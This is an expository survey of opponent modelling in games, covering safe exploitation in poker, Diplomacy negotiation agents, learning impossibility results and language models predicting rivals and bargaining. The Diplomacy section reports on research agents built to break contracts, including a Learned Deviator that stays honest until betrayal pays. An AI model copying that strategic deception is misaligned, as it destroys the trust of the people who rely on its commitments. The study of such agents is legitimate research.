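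This is easy in matching pennies, but searching directly through all the ε-safe strategies takes too much computation in poker. Johanson and colleagues found an indirect way, which they call a restricted Nash response. The agent assumes that with probability w the opponent follows the model, and that with probability 1 − w it plays as well as it can against the agent:

assumed opponent = w × model + (1 − w) × free opponent

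In the modified game, the opponent follows the model with probability w and is otherwise free to choose its strategy. At equilibrium, the agent plays a best response to this mixture, and the free part of the opponent plays a best response to the agent. If w is 0, the agent plays an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and if w is 1, it plays a best response to the model.

*Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes the modified game as two copies of the original, with a random draw deciding which one is played. In one copy the opponent has to follow the model, and in the other it chooses its own moves. The agent doesn't know which copy it is in, so it needs one strategy that does well across both. Any program that can find an equilibrium of the original game can also solve the modified one. Johanson and colleagues needed less than a day per strategy on a computer of the time.

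They also proved that each restricted Nash response with w above 0 earns the most against the model of any strategy with the same limit on losses. An agent can therefore try several values of w, measure the exploitability of each result, and keep one with an acceptable level of risk. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) extends the approach to games with more players by giving each opponent's model its own weight.

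In matching pennies, the method only reproduces the break-even calculation. If w is below 0.71, the free part of the opponent can show enough tails to cancel the model's heads, so the matcher tosses a coin. Above 0.71 it can't, and the matcher always shows heads. Poker, however, has many separate decisions, and some of an opponent's mistakes are much safer to exploit than others, so the agent can exploit the safest ones first as w rises.

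The gain can be large relative to the risk. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, tested the method in Leduc hold'em, a very small form of poker. Against one strongly biased opponent, w = 0.5 earned 46 per cent of what a best response would have gained, with only 6 per cent of the best response's exploitability. An agent that instead chose at random before each hand between the best response and an equilibrium strategy would have to play the best response in 46 per cent of hands to earn the same gain, and its exploitability could be nearly half that of the best response.

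### Trusting some parts of a model more than others

A restricted Nash response uses the same w everywhere, although the agent may have seen thousands of examples of one situation and none of another. Johanson and Bowling (2009) showed in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* how much harm this can do. Their opponent, modelled on an overaggressive program called Orange, was so close to equilibrium that even a perfect counter-strategy could win only 28 thousandths of a bet per game from it.

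The first model was built from a million of the program's games. As w, the weight given to the model, increased, the counter-strategies won more against the model, but beyond a certain point they did worse against the real program. With fewer than 100,000 games, increasing w made the counter-strategies both easier to exploit and less profitable. The agent was giving up safety to exploit weaknesses that the model had but the real program did not.

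The usefulness of the data also depended on whom the program had been playing. Data from games against a copy of itself were useless, although they showed it playing normally. Many situations never arose in those games, and the model filled the gaps by assuming that the program would always call. Games against a simple player that never folded and otherwise called or raised at random gave better data, because they drew the program into many more situations.

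Their solution, the data-biased response, sets the weight separately for each situation I that the opponent can distinguish:

assumed opponent in I = w(I) × model in I + (1 − w(I)) × free opponent in I

The model's weight in each situation depends on how much the agent trusts it there. Suppose the designer sets the weight at n/(n + 10), where n is the number of times the agent has seen the opponent act in that situation. If the opponent has responded to an opening raise 90 times, the weight is 0.9. If a rare sequence of bets has come up only twice, the weight is 0.17. If it has never come up, the weight is 0, and the agent prepares for the opponent's best play. Johanson and Bowling report that data-biased responses did well even with very little data.

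More observations reduce the distortion that chance causes in a model, but they do little to rule out deception, because a rival can fake the same habit 90 times. So the agent still needs a limit on its total exploitability, even when it has many observations.

### Risking only what the rival has given away

All these methods risk some loss. An agent can avoid this by risking only what it has already gained from the opponent's mistakes. In 2011, Ganzfried and Sandholm conjectured that nobody could exploit an opponent without risking a payoff below the value of the game. They disproved this in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015).

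Their method depends on what they call gifts, which are moves that lose money even against an equilibrium strategy. Jeary and Turrini explain how the agent keeps a running budget, k, that starts at zero. While it has too little to cover the risk, it plays an equilibrium strategy. Once k is at least as large as the exploitability of the best response to its model, it plays that best response. After each round,

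new k = old k + expected payoff against the rival's move − value of the game

The payoff here is an average over the agent's own random choices, so a lucky coin toss adds nothing.

Ordinary matching pennies contains no gifts, since flipping a fair coin earns the matcher zero on average whatever the rival shows. The budget stays at zero, so the matcher can never safely exploit anyone. Now suppose that the rival sometimes drops its coin and forfeits half a point, and that the matcher's model predicts that the rival favours heads.

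| Round | Matcher's strategy | Rival | Budget afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coin toss | Heads | 0 |
| 2 | Coin toss | Drops coin | 0.5 |
| 3 | Coin toss | Drops coin | 1 |
| 4 | Heads | Heads | 2 |
| 5 | Heads | Tails | 1 |
| 6 | Heads | Tails | 0 |
| 7 | Coin toss | Tails | 0 |

The two dropped coins cover the possible loss from one risky round. The matcher wins that round, and the winnings cover the possible loss from another. The rival then switches to exploit the matcher and takes everything back, but can't push the matcher's expected total below zero. If the rival had kept showing heads, the matcher would have kept winning.

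Hidden cards make gifts harder to measure in poker. The version described by Jeary and Turrini has access to the opponent's cards at the end of each hand, but not to what the opponent would have done if the hand had gone differently. It assumes the opponent would have played as well as possible in every unobserved situation, so it counts only the losses that the observed actions prove.

The original method also needs an exact equilibrium strategy, which nobody has for full-size no-limit poker, so Jeary and Turrini replace the value of the game with the worst result the agent's starting strategy could get. A matcher that normally shows heads 55 per cent of the time could lose 0.1 per round, so any better result counts as a gift. Each time the rival shows heads, the matcher expects to gain 0.1, and its budget rises by 0.2. After five heads the budget is 1, enough to cover the extra 0.9 per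 round that it would risk by always showing heads. The guarantee is weaker, because the matcher may now lose up to 0.1 per round on average. Jeary and Turrini found that their versions helped in simplified forms of poker.

McCracken and Bowling's earlier method also changes its limit during play, but it adds a small allowance every round whether or not the rival makes a mistake. With an allowance of 1/t in round t, the total is about 5.2 points after 100 rounds and 7.5 after 1,000, which averages 0.052 and 0.0075 per round. The allowance lets an agent start exploiting its rival even in matching pennies. But the method is safe only in the long run, and a short match could end before the average loss becomes negligible.

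### Poker without adaptation

Pluribus, a program that Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm presented in 2019, avoided the risks of acting on a wrong opponent model because it did not try to learn how any particular opponent played. It computed a basic strategy in advance by playing against copies of itself, then improved on it by searching ahead during each hand. In six-player no-limit Texas hold'em against groups of five professionals, it won about 5 big blinds per 100 hands over 10,000 hands, after an adjustment for luck.

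Pluribus used static opponent models, so a professional who folded too often in the first thousand hands faced the same strategy in the next thousand. It estimated which cards a player was likely to hold by assuming that the player followed Pluribus's own strategy. Its search let each opponent choose among four strategies for the rest of the hand.

Pluribus's success shows that a program can beat very good players without adapting to them, but the match did not show how much more Pluribus could have won by adapting. Equilibrium play guarantees nothing with six players, so Pluribus's results are better evidence for its strategy than any theorem.

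Researchers have since tried to let agents adapt while still controlling the risk. Li and Huang's method looks for actions that an opponent takes much more or less often than an equilibrium player would. Suppose an equilibrium player would raise 30 per cent of the time, and the agent's confidence interval for the opponent runs from 45 to 75 per cent. The whole interval is more than 10 percentage points above 30, so the agent treats the difference as real. To be cautious, it then uses the low end of the interval and assumes that the opponent raises only 15 percentage points more often than an equilibrium player would.

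The agent next calculates restricted responses with different weights. Before it plays one, it computes the most any opponent could win against that complete strategy. If that amount exceeds a budget set by the user, the agent discards the strategy and tries a lower weight. The check does not use the opponent model, so an error in the model can make the agent miss a chance to win more but can't raise the expected loss above the budget.

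Li and Huang tested their method in Leduc hold'em against 24 scripted opponents. It gained 6.2 times as much as a method that exploited a weakness fully, but only after its winnings had confirmed it. That second method never started exploiting any of the 12 opponents whose mistakes were small and spread over many decisions. A third method, which responded immediately to the current estimate, lost 0.66 chips per hand against one opponent. A random mixture of equilibrium play and best response, based on the same estimates as Li and Huang's method, could be exploited for 13.6 times the budget.

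The check requires a game small enough for the program to calculate the best possible reply exactly, and full-size poker is far too large. The agent also needs time to gather evidence, and in a somewhat larger version of Leduc, short matches often ended before it had enough to confirm a weakness.

### Punishing and deviating agents in Diplomacy

The poker methods guard against the opponent's worst-case reaction. In games that aren't zero-sum, an agent can also try to influence that reaction, for example by making the opponent worse off if it betrays the agent.

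In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) studied agents that could agree on contracts for the coming turn. Depending on the rules, two players could either promise not to attack each other or agree on the exact moves of all their units. Agents that always kept their contracts won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that couldn't negotiate.

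These honest agents had a static model of their partners, since they expected everyone to honour every contract. Kramár and colleagues introduced a "Conditional Deviator", which signs a contract, assumes that its partner will keep it, and then looks for the move that benefits it most, even if the contract forbids that move. Deviators won two to three times as often as the honest agents. An agent that ignored its contracts also did significantly better than the honest agents.

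The researchers then gave the honest agents two possible defences. "Binary Negotiators" refuse all further contracts with anyone who breaks one. "Sanctioning Agents" go further and try to make the offender lose. If V_i is the agent's own estimated chance of winning and V_j is the offender's, a Sanctioning Agent chooses its moves to maximise

V_i − αV_j

with α set to 1. Suppose one move gives the agent a 20 per cent chance and the offender 25 per cent, while another gives them 17 and 15 per cent. The differences are −5 and +2 percentage points, so the agent picks the second move and gives up 3 points of its own to take 10 from the offender.

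Both defences use about the simplest possible dynamic model, a record of whether each player has ever broken a contract. Refusing to deal with offenders greatly reduced their advantage and sometimes reversed it. When Sanctioning Agents were in the majority, they won more often than Conditional Deviators.

Kramár and colleagues next built a rival that takes the punishment into account. Their "Learned Deviator" keeps its contracts until a turn when the immediate gain from breaking one is above a threshold and the other players' remaining ability to retaliate is below a second threshold. From then on it behaves like a Conditional Deviator. The researchers tuned the thresholds by running over 40,000 games for each setting, with one Learned Deviator against six Sanctioning Agents.

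| | Peace contracts | Contracts on exact moves |
|---|---|---|
| Learned Deviator's advantage in win rate | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Contracts it honoured | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of its first betrayal | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a betrayal | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Share of those games it won | 53.1% | 52.6% |

The threat of punishment removed nearly all the advantage of cheating and made almost all promises reliable. The Learned Deviator waits to betray its opponents until they are weak, when it is probably already winning, so the high share of wins after a betrayal doesn't mean that betrayal caused them.

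A partner that looked only at the Learned Deviator's record would rate it as almost perfectly honest, and with peace contracts would be right about 499 times in 500. The exception comes when betrayal would harm the partner most. Even a state-dependent rule based on whether the Deviator would gain from betrayal in the current position would give a better warning than this record.

Punishment also hurts the agents that carry it out. Kramár and colleagues found that agents could gain by no longer punishing, or by breaking contracts themselves, so the arrangement was only close to an equilibrium. Bachrach and Kramár (2022), in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, suggest that repeated games against the same players, or a reputation system, might help sustain it.

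### What no learner can predict

Better learning can't always make a rival who reacts predictable. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, proved that in some games two perfectly rational players can't both learn to predict each other, whatever learning rules they use.

In one example, two players play a version of matching pennies for prizes such as ice cream and crisps instead of money. Their tastes never change, but each player knows only their own. They play once a day and see each other's choice, and each uses these choices to try to estimate the probability that the other will show heads next time.

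Suppose first that the players care only about the next round. If the matcher's prediction makes heads even slightly more attractive than tails, a rational matcher will show heads for certain. A rival that predicts this will show tails for certain. But a matcher that predicted tails would have shown tails itself, so the two players' predictions can't both be right. Both players can predict accurately only if at least one of them randomises.

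But a perfectly rational player randomises only when it is exactly indifferent between heads and tails, and for given tastes, only one prediction about the other player makes it indifferent. After ten rounds there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible histories of play, and a learning rule produces one prediction from each. Because tastes can take any value in a continuous range, the chance that any of these predictions makes a player exactly indifferent is zero, so at least one player's prediction must be wrong.

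James Jordan used this argument in 1993 for players who ignore the future. Foster and Young extended it to players who plan ahead and may accept a loss now to influence later rounds. Their theorem covers two-player zero-sum games in which every equilibrium requires both players to randomize over all their actions. Small random changes to the payoffs leave each player uncertain of the other's. The players are perfectly rational and learn only from each other's moves. With probability 1, at least one of them never learns to predict the other, and their play never settles close to equilibrium.

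"Never learns to predict" means the average squared error of the predictions doesn't shrink to zero. The player may still predict well in many rounds. An outside observer may also see a regular pattern, as in how often each action is played overall in fictitious play.

The theorem does not apply to a stationary opponent, because a player can eventually learn that opponent's frequencies by counting its moves. It also depends on players being perfectly rational. A player who treated a tiny difference in payoff as a tie could randomise without being exactly indifferent, and the argument would no longer rule out good predictions.

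An earlier result by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer seems to conflict with this one. They showed that rational players learn to predict each other if their initial beliefs give some probability, however small, to the strategies the others are really using. John Nachbar replied that this condition is very hard to meet in games like matching pennies. Suppose each player believes that the other shows heads with some fixed but unknown probability. Depending on its latest estimate, each then shows heads for certain in some rounds and tails for certain in others, so neither plays with the fixed probability that the other assumes. An agent that chooses from a list of types has the same problem, because a rival that is also learning may not match any type on the list.

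## How well language models revise their expectations during play

A large language model can play a repeated game without a list of opponent types or a hand-written updating rule. Each round, a program gives the model the rules and the record of play so far, and the model replies with a move. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same throughout the match, but its replies can still depend on the rival's past moves. Any opponent model it uses can therefore be dynamic, like that of the poker network whose inputs included a record of the opponent's actions.

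However, a language model's updating rule is hidden. In fictitious play, the tally shows what the player expects and why. A language model that changes its move may have predicted what the rival will do next, or it may only be avoiding a move that just lost. Researchers can ask the model to write a forecast before it moves. The forecast may influence the move, since the model can draw on text it has already written, but writing the forecast first doesn't prove that the model used it.

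### Payoff, forecast and belief

*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) studied this using hide-and-seek with two hiding places. The game is equivalent to matching pennies, with the seeker as the player who wants a match.

Suppose the language model is the seeker, and its rival believes the model will look in place A with probability 0.6. To avoid the model, the rival hides in place B with probability, say, 0.7. A researcher can measure the model's payoff, how accurately it forecasts the rival's move (0.7 for place B), and how accurately it estimates the rival's belief (0.6 for place A).

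A player can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. A seeker that forecasts B with probability 0.99 is far off but still looks in the right place. If the true probability of B were 0.52, a forecast of 0.49 would be off by only 0.03, but the seeker would look in the wrong place.

Xie and colleagues used programs as opponents so that they would know the true values. Of the three simple programs, one chooses at random with a fixed bias, one learns which choices have been rewarded, and one, called win-stay, lose-shift, repeats a choice that won and drops one that lost. The others model the player they face. ToM0 (for "theory of mind") estimates how often the player picks each place, ToM1 allows for a player who is making such estimates about it, and ToM2 allows for a player who uses ToM1's strategy. Each live test consisted of 20 matches of 50 rounds.

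Qwen2.5, a family of open models from 2024, did worse against ToM2 than a coin toss, which scores zero on average. The 3-billion-parameter version lost 4.9 points per match as seeker and 11.1 as hider, and the 72-billion-parameter version lost 13.0 and 16.1. The larger model was apparently easier to predict. Setting models to reason longer before answering brought no consistent gain.

### Asking for a forecast first

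In the ordinary version, the model replied with only a move. In the structured version, it first named the rival's strategy, predicted the rival's next move and stated its own best reply. Against ToM2, the structured version raised GPT-5.4's payoff as hider by 9.0 points per match, or four or five more wins in 50 rounds. Its payoff as seeker rose by 1.7 points, which could be chance.

The same request lowered Qwen2.5-32B's payoff against the win-stay, lose-shift rival by 26.8 points as seeker and 31.9 as hider, equivalent to losing 13 to 16 more rounds per match. This rival is easy to beat because its last result determines its next move. In one of the two roles, Qwen2.5-72B won 49 of 50 rounds in every match when it replied with only a move. A model can evidently pick up the pattern without describing it, and asking for a description can make it play worse.

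A smaller model shows one way this could happen. A seeker who has predicted the rival's move only has to copy it. But when Qwen2.5-7B played ToM2 as seeker, its stated best reply was the right response to its own prediction in only 394 of 1,000 decisions, which is worse than chance. Even an accurate prediction would usually have led it to the wrong place. As hider, it stated the right response to its prediction 959 times.

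The comparisons for the Qwen models are rougher than those for GPT-5.4 because they come from separate runs with somewhat different prompts. One structured prompt also wrongly asked hiders to predict the rival's "hiding action", but that mistake can't explain the seeker's loss of 26.8. Forecasting prompts can help weaker models too. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues found that asking a model to predict its partner's move could improve coordination, where the players' interests agree.

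### Using a belief and inferring one

To find out whether GPT-5.4 had trouble inferring the rival's belief or acting on it, Xie and colleagues had it make 54 decisions in situations from six recorded matches. It chose the best action 66.7 per cent of the time when it relied on its own estimate of the rival's belief, and 96.3 per cent when the researchers supplied the true belief. Its choices were much worse when they supplied beliefs from other matches instead, so the benefit came from the content of the true beliefs and not just from being given a number.

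This is an easy test of acting on a belief. A hiding rival avoids the place where it expects the model to look, and a seeking rival goes where it expects the model to hide. In both cases the model's best choice is the one the rival doesn't expect. GPT-5.4 could score well by applying that rule, without any wider understanding of how its rival thinks.

Inferring the rival's belief from the record was much harder. In 24 other matches, GPT-5.4's reports of that belief had a root-mean-square error of 16 percentage points, compared with 11 for answering "50 per cent" every time. Its forecasts of the rival's move had an error of 25 points by the same measure, or 24 when it also reported the belief, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

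The record contained more information than GPT-5.4 extracted. A predictor trained on other matches with the same kinds of rival had a typical error of 14 points, though this training gave it an advantage over GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 had trouble mainly when it had to discover what kind of learner it was facing, as players of real games usually must. When it was given the rival's exact updating rules, it calculated the probability of the next move to within a tenth of a percentage point in 52 of 54 cases.

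### What training changed

Xie and colleagues also retrained Qwen2.5-7B on examples of good replies. As seeker against ToM2, the model went from losing an average of 13.5 points per match to winning 2.3. As hider, it cut its average loss from 14.4 points to 1.2. The skill carried over only partly to a new rival, GPT-5.4, against which the retrained model won 1.9 points per match as seeker but lost 14.7 as hider. A version also trained to write out its forecast played better than before training too, but its reports of the rival's belief remained less accurate than making the same guess every time.

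Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for correct predictions and replies, produced even more uneven results. After 600 updates, one version won 38.3 points per match as seeker against win-stay, lose-shift but only 1.0 against ToM2, and it lost 8.6 against GPT-5.4. Another version almost always chose the move that followed from its forecast, but its forecasts were worse than a constant guess.

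Training directly on the rival's true probabilities improved the forecasts. The researchers first told the model the rival's type and settings in every example. They then continued training in two ways, either keeping this information in every example or leaving it out of half of them.

| Training | Typical error when told the rival's type | Typical error when not told |
|---|---|---|
| Always told | 11.0 points | 22.8 points |
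| Further training, always told | 9.6 | 22.2 |
| Further training, told half the time | 9.4 | 18.3 |

The model had learned to predict opponents whose type it was given. Training without that label improved its predictions of ToM1 and ToM2 opponents but worsened its predictions of ToM0 opponents.

Xie and colleagues list several limits of their study. They used one game with two actions, where a simple habit and a correct belief often lead to the same move. The forecasting tests used recorded matches, so the model's choices couldn't influence the rival. Nobody has yet tested the retrained forecasters in live play. Some comparisons rest on only six matches, and the researchers ran each training method once.

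### Rivals with fixed habits

A rival whose habits don't change should be easier to predict, since an accurate forecast only requires counting its past moves. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tested three open models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B) against such rivals in two-action games. They looked for an opponent model inside each network by fitting a probe, a simple formula that predicts the rival's true action frequencies from the network's internal activity just before the network moves.

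The probe's estimates were more accurate than the ones the models gave when asked. The models also played much worse than the probe's estimates allowed. In about 95 per cent of games, a best response to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's own play. Llama got only 34 per cent of the way from random play to perfect play. One cause was that the models preferred the letter A and often failed to choose B when it was the better action.

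Sobotka and colleagues also compared the models' updating with Bayes' rule in games where the rival was one of two types. Llama's internal estimate moved by about the right amount after each observation early in a match, but too little later. By round 10, the correlation between the models' internal updates and the correct ones had fallen below half its initial value. A model that gradually stops reacting would be slow to notice a rival who changes type, much like a player who keeps a full count of the rival's past moves. The rival's first and latest moves were also easier to recover from the network's activity than those in between, so a rival might be able to hide a change in the middle of a match.

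These results seem to contradict those of Xie and colleagues, who found that GPT-5.4 used beliefs well but inferred them badly. Differences in the tasks and models probably explain the discrepancy. Counting a fixed rival's moves is easier than inferring what a learning rival believes. Sobotka and colleagues also required their models to reply with a single letter, so the models could not work out a best response in writing. With the newer GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between stated beliefs and actions largely disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

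Models that reason before answering can do very well against fixed habits. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared such models with 411 people at rock-paper-scissors. Each game lasted 300 rounds against one of 15 programs. Some programs followed a simple pattern 90 per cent of the time, while others searched for patterns in their opponent's moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than the people did and beat more complex programs.

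Wang and colleagues then used an automated search to find short programs that predict each player's choices. The best simple program for Gemini 2.5 Pro contained a more elaborate opponent model than the best one for people. This evidence is indirect, because a program can predict a player's moves without working the way the player does. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, fitted several models to the choices of people and language models in a repeated inspection game. One was fictitious play, one allowed for a player's influence on the rival's expectations, and one never updated. The last is a useful check, because a player who varies its moves at random can look adaptive.

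### Writing the opponent model down

Language models are unreliable at updating their own expectations, so researchers have built systems in which a separate program maintains the opponent model as text or numbers. The three systems below used GPT-4o, DeepSeek v4 flash with reasoning mode off, and Qwen3.5-397B. Stronger models have since appeared and may need less help.

*SOM* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) separates building the opponent model from using it. This model is a graph whose arrows run from what the rival can see, through its possible reasons, to its action. At first, every observation points directly to the action. After each move, the language model suggests what the rival may have been thinking. The system adds these reasons to the graph, counts how often each recurs, and drops the rare ones. The language model predicts the next move by working through the graph one step at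 a time, using examples of reasoning that led to correct predictions about the same rival.

In one test game, each player picks a number from 1 to 100, and whoever is closest to 80 per cent of the average wins. A player who expects an average of 50 should pick 40, unless the others reason the same way. SOM won 53 per cent of games on average across several kinds of opponent. The best of the other methods, which reasons explicitly about what others expect, won 45 per cent, and the language model on its own won 8 per cent. In an auction game where players bid for water to stay alive, SOM survived 7.8 rounds on average, compared with 7.1 for the same runner-up.

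Cao and colleagues added SOM's parts one at a time in the number game, against GPT-4o players who reasoned step by step.

| Version | Error in predicting the rival | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 43.0% | 4% |
| With a fixed graph | 30.4% | 19% |
| With intermediate reasons | 27.1% | 51% |
| With rare reasons removed | 26.9% | 54% |
| With examples of correct reasoning | 25.3% | 61% |

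The fixed graph improved prediction the most. Adding intermediate reasons reduced the error by only 3.3 percentage points but increased wins the most. Only the closest player wins the game, so small errors may decide the result. The added reasoning could also have improved the choice of a number in ways the error doesn't capture.

The main comparisons give little evidence of how well SOM revises its graph during a contest, because Cao and colleagues froze the graph's structure after five practice games. In a separate test they let SOM keep learning, and its predictions and win rate improved over successive games. A finished graph also helped other models. Llama-3-8B won 7 per cent of its games with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 31 per cent with a graph and examples that GPT-4o had collected about the same opponent. Cao and colleagues point out that the graph's arrows are guesses based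 on observed behaviour, and nobody has verified that they describe the opponent's real reasons.

### Starting from equilibrium play

*SAGE* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from an approximate equilibrium strategy that a program computes before play. At each decision, the language model sees how often that strategy would choose each action, along with a belief about which of six styles the opponent has. The model may depart from the equilibrium advice if the belief justifies doing so. Finally, the system looks up similar situations from earlier games and suggests possibilities the model may have overlooked, such as an opponent saving a high card for later.

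The belief combines all past games with the last ten:

belief in a style = 0.85 × belief from all games + 0.15 × belief from recent games

The small weight on recent games makes the belief stable but slow to change. If the belief in a style is 90 per cent based on the whole record and zero based on the last ten games, the combined belief is still 76.5 per cent.

Chen and colleagues tested SAGE in Leduc hold'em, Liar's Dice and Goofspiel, a game in which players bid cards for prizes. Most opponents were language models told to play in a particular style. The table gives average winnings per game.

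| Player | Leduc hold'em | Liar's Dice | Goofspiel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.778 | 0.217 | 1.444 |
| With equilibrium advice only | 0.953 | 0.394 | 1.411 |
| With belief about style only | 0.928 | 0.200 | 2.050 |
| Equilibrium program | 0.914 | 0.367 | 1.081 |
| SAGE | 1.139 | 0.494 | 2.744 |

Hypothetical Minds was the only other language-model system tested that beat SAGE in any of the games. It won 2.836 in Goofspiel but used about 40 times as much text per game as SAGE. When Chen and colleagues removed SAGE's belief about the opponent, its winnings fell by 0.969 in Goofspiel but by only 0.125 in Leduc and 0.061 in Liar's Dice. SAGE also identified opponents' styles most reliably in Goofspiel. In Liar's Dice, it consistently mistook one kind of player for a random one.

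SAGE can depart from equilibrium on very little evidence. In one example that Chen and colleagues present as successful exploitation, it held a jack with a king on the table, where the equilibrium strategy checks 99.3 per cent of the time. SAGE bluffed with a bet of 4 chips because the opponent looked like a "nit", a cautious player who folds too often, and it won the hand. But it gave that style a probability of only 17.6 per cent, when each of the six styles would get 16.7 per cent with no evidence at all. Unlike the safe exploitation methods for poker, SAGE doesn't limit how much it can lose on such a guess. In Leduc, it lost almost 3 chips per game to the same language model with equilibrium advice alone.

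Chen and colleagues also had opponents change style halfway through 40 games. They compared SAGE with a version that updates its belief by Bayes' rule and gives recent games no extra weight. The table gives total winnings before and after the change.

| Player | Leduc hold'em | Liar's Dice | Goofspiel |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | +4, then +19 | +10, then +24 | +62, then +236 |
| SAGE with Bayes' rule | −24, then +17 | +16, then +10 | +11, then +46 |
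| Equilibrium program | −5, then +15 | +18, then +24 | +15, then +92 |
| Language model alone | −13, then +17 | +6, then −4 | +13, then +139 |

They attribute SAGE's lead over the Bayesian version to better adaptation. Liar's Dice fits that explanation, since SAGE was behind before the opponent changed and ahead afterward. In Goofspiel, however, SAGE was already earning five to six times as much before the change, so much of its lead must have another cause. In Leduc, the two versions did about equally well after the change. The equilibrium program, which never adapts, won the most overall in Liar's Dice. With only a few dozen games per result, luck could also explain some of these gaps.

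SAGE can still help when the language model is better. With Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, SAGE outperformed the model alone at every size, and in Leduc its advantage seemed to grow with model size.

### Testing a revision before adopting it

A player who changes strategy and then wins more can't be sure that the change helped, because the rivals may have changed too. *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a system called OASE. Each agent follows up to five written rules, such as "bid 90 per cent of what the item is worth to you". A language model proposes four revised sets of rules at a time. OASE then plays each revision and the current rules in 64 simulated rounds, against the same past versions of the rivals and with the same random draws. It adopts a revision only if the average gain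 is at least 0.005.

The real rivals keep changing, but the simulated ones are static. The simulated rivals come from the last eight generations of play, so a revision that works only against a rival's newest version is less likely to pass. Testing both sets of rules on the same random draws halved the variance of the estimated gain, because luck then contributes less to the difference between them.

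Zhang and colleagues compared OASE with a method that revises the rules from the record of play without testing them. In an auction with four bidders, where each item's value to a bidder is a random number between 0 and 1, the equilibrium strategy is to bid three quarters of the value. After 15 generations, the average distance from that strategy was 0.057 with OASE and 0.133 without testing. In a market where four firms choose how much to produce, the distances were 0.065 with OASE and 0.077 without testing.

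OASE adopted fewer than one revision per generation across its four agents, while the other method adopted almost four. Zhang and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the test caused the better result, since they didn't run OASE without it. Playing close to equilibrium is also different from exploiting particular rivals, such as bidders who reliably bid too little.

### Bargaining between language models

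In bargaining experiments, researchers can separate what a model infers about the other side from how it uses that information by controlling what each side knows. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) has language models haggle over a price with a simulated partner whose price limit, urgency and negotiating stance are hidden from the model but known to the tester. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car and varied whether each side received a ranked summary of the other's priorities. They repeated the experiments with DeepSeek-R1.

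A contract had ten terms, including price, delivery time, colour and warranty. As in the negotiation competitions, each side's utility was a weighted sum. It was scaled so that 0 was the point at which that side would walk away and 1 was its ideal deal. The table shows the Qwen results, with 100 negotiations in each row.

| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | No deal |
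|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer, whose gain of 0.069 is more than three times its standard error. The seller's loss of 0.044 is less certain, but there is no sign that the seller benefited. More negotiations also failed. When only the buyer was informed, its gain was small enough to be due to chance.

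The models had understood the information. Cosentino and colleagues examined their written reasoning and found that by the middle of a negotiation, informed buyers were right about the seller's priorities more than 70 per cent of the time. Even uninformed models did better than chance. But sellers tended to move their offers towards what they thought the buyer wanted without getting anything important in return. When the two sides wanted different models of car or different interiors, the buyer usually got its choice, and the seller did not get a noticeably higher price in exchange.

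The final price depended much more on the first price anyone mentioned than on how much either side cared about price. A partner who knew this could gain by opening with an extreme offer, without learning anything about the other side's preferences.

Cosentino and colleagues then required both sides to plan a trade before every offer, naming something to give up and something to ask for. When both sides knew each other's priorities, the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13 to 20 per cent, and the deals they reached were no closer to Pareto efficiency. A proposal could be sensible on its own but still conflict with the other side's plan.

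The test agent in the Delft experiments could not give away value this way, because it used its opponent model only to choose among offers that were about equally good for itself. A language model could estimate the partner's priorities, and such a program could then use the estimate to choose offers. Cosentino and colleagues did not test that combination, but they recommend searching explicitly over sequences of offers and training models on whole negotiations instead of single replies.
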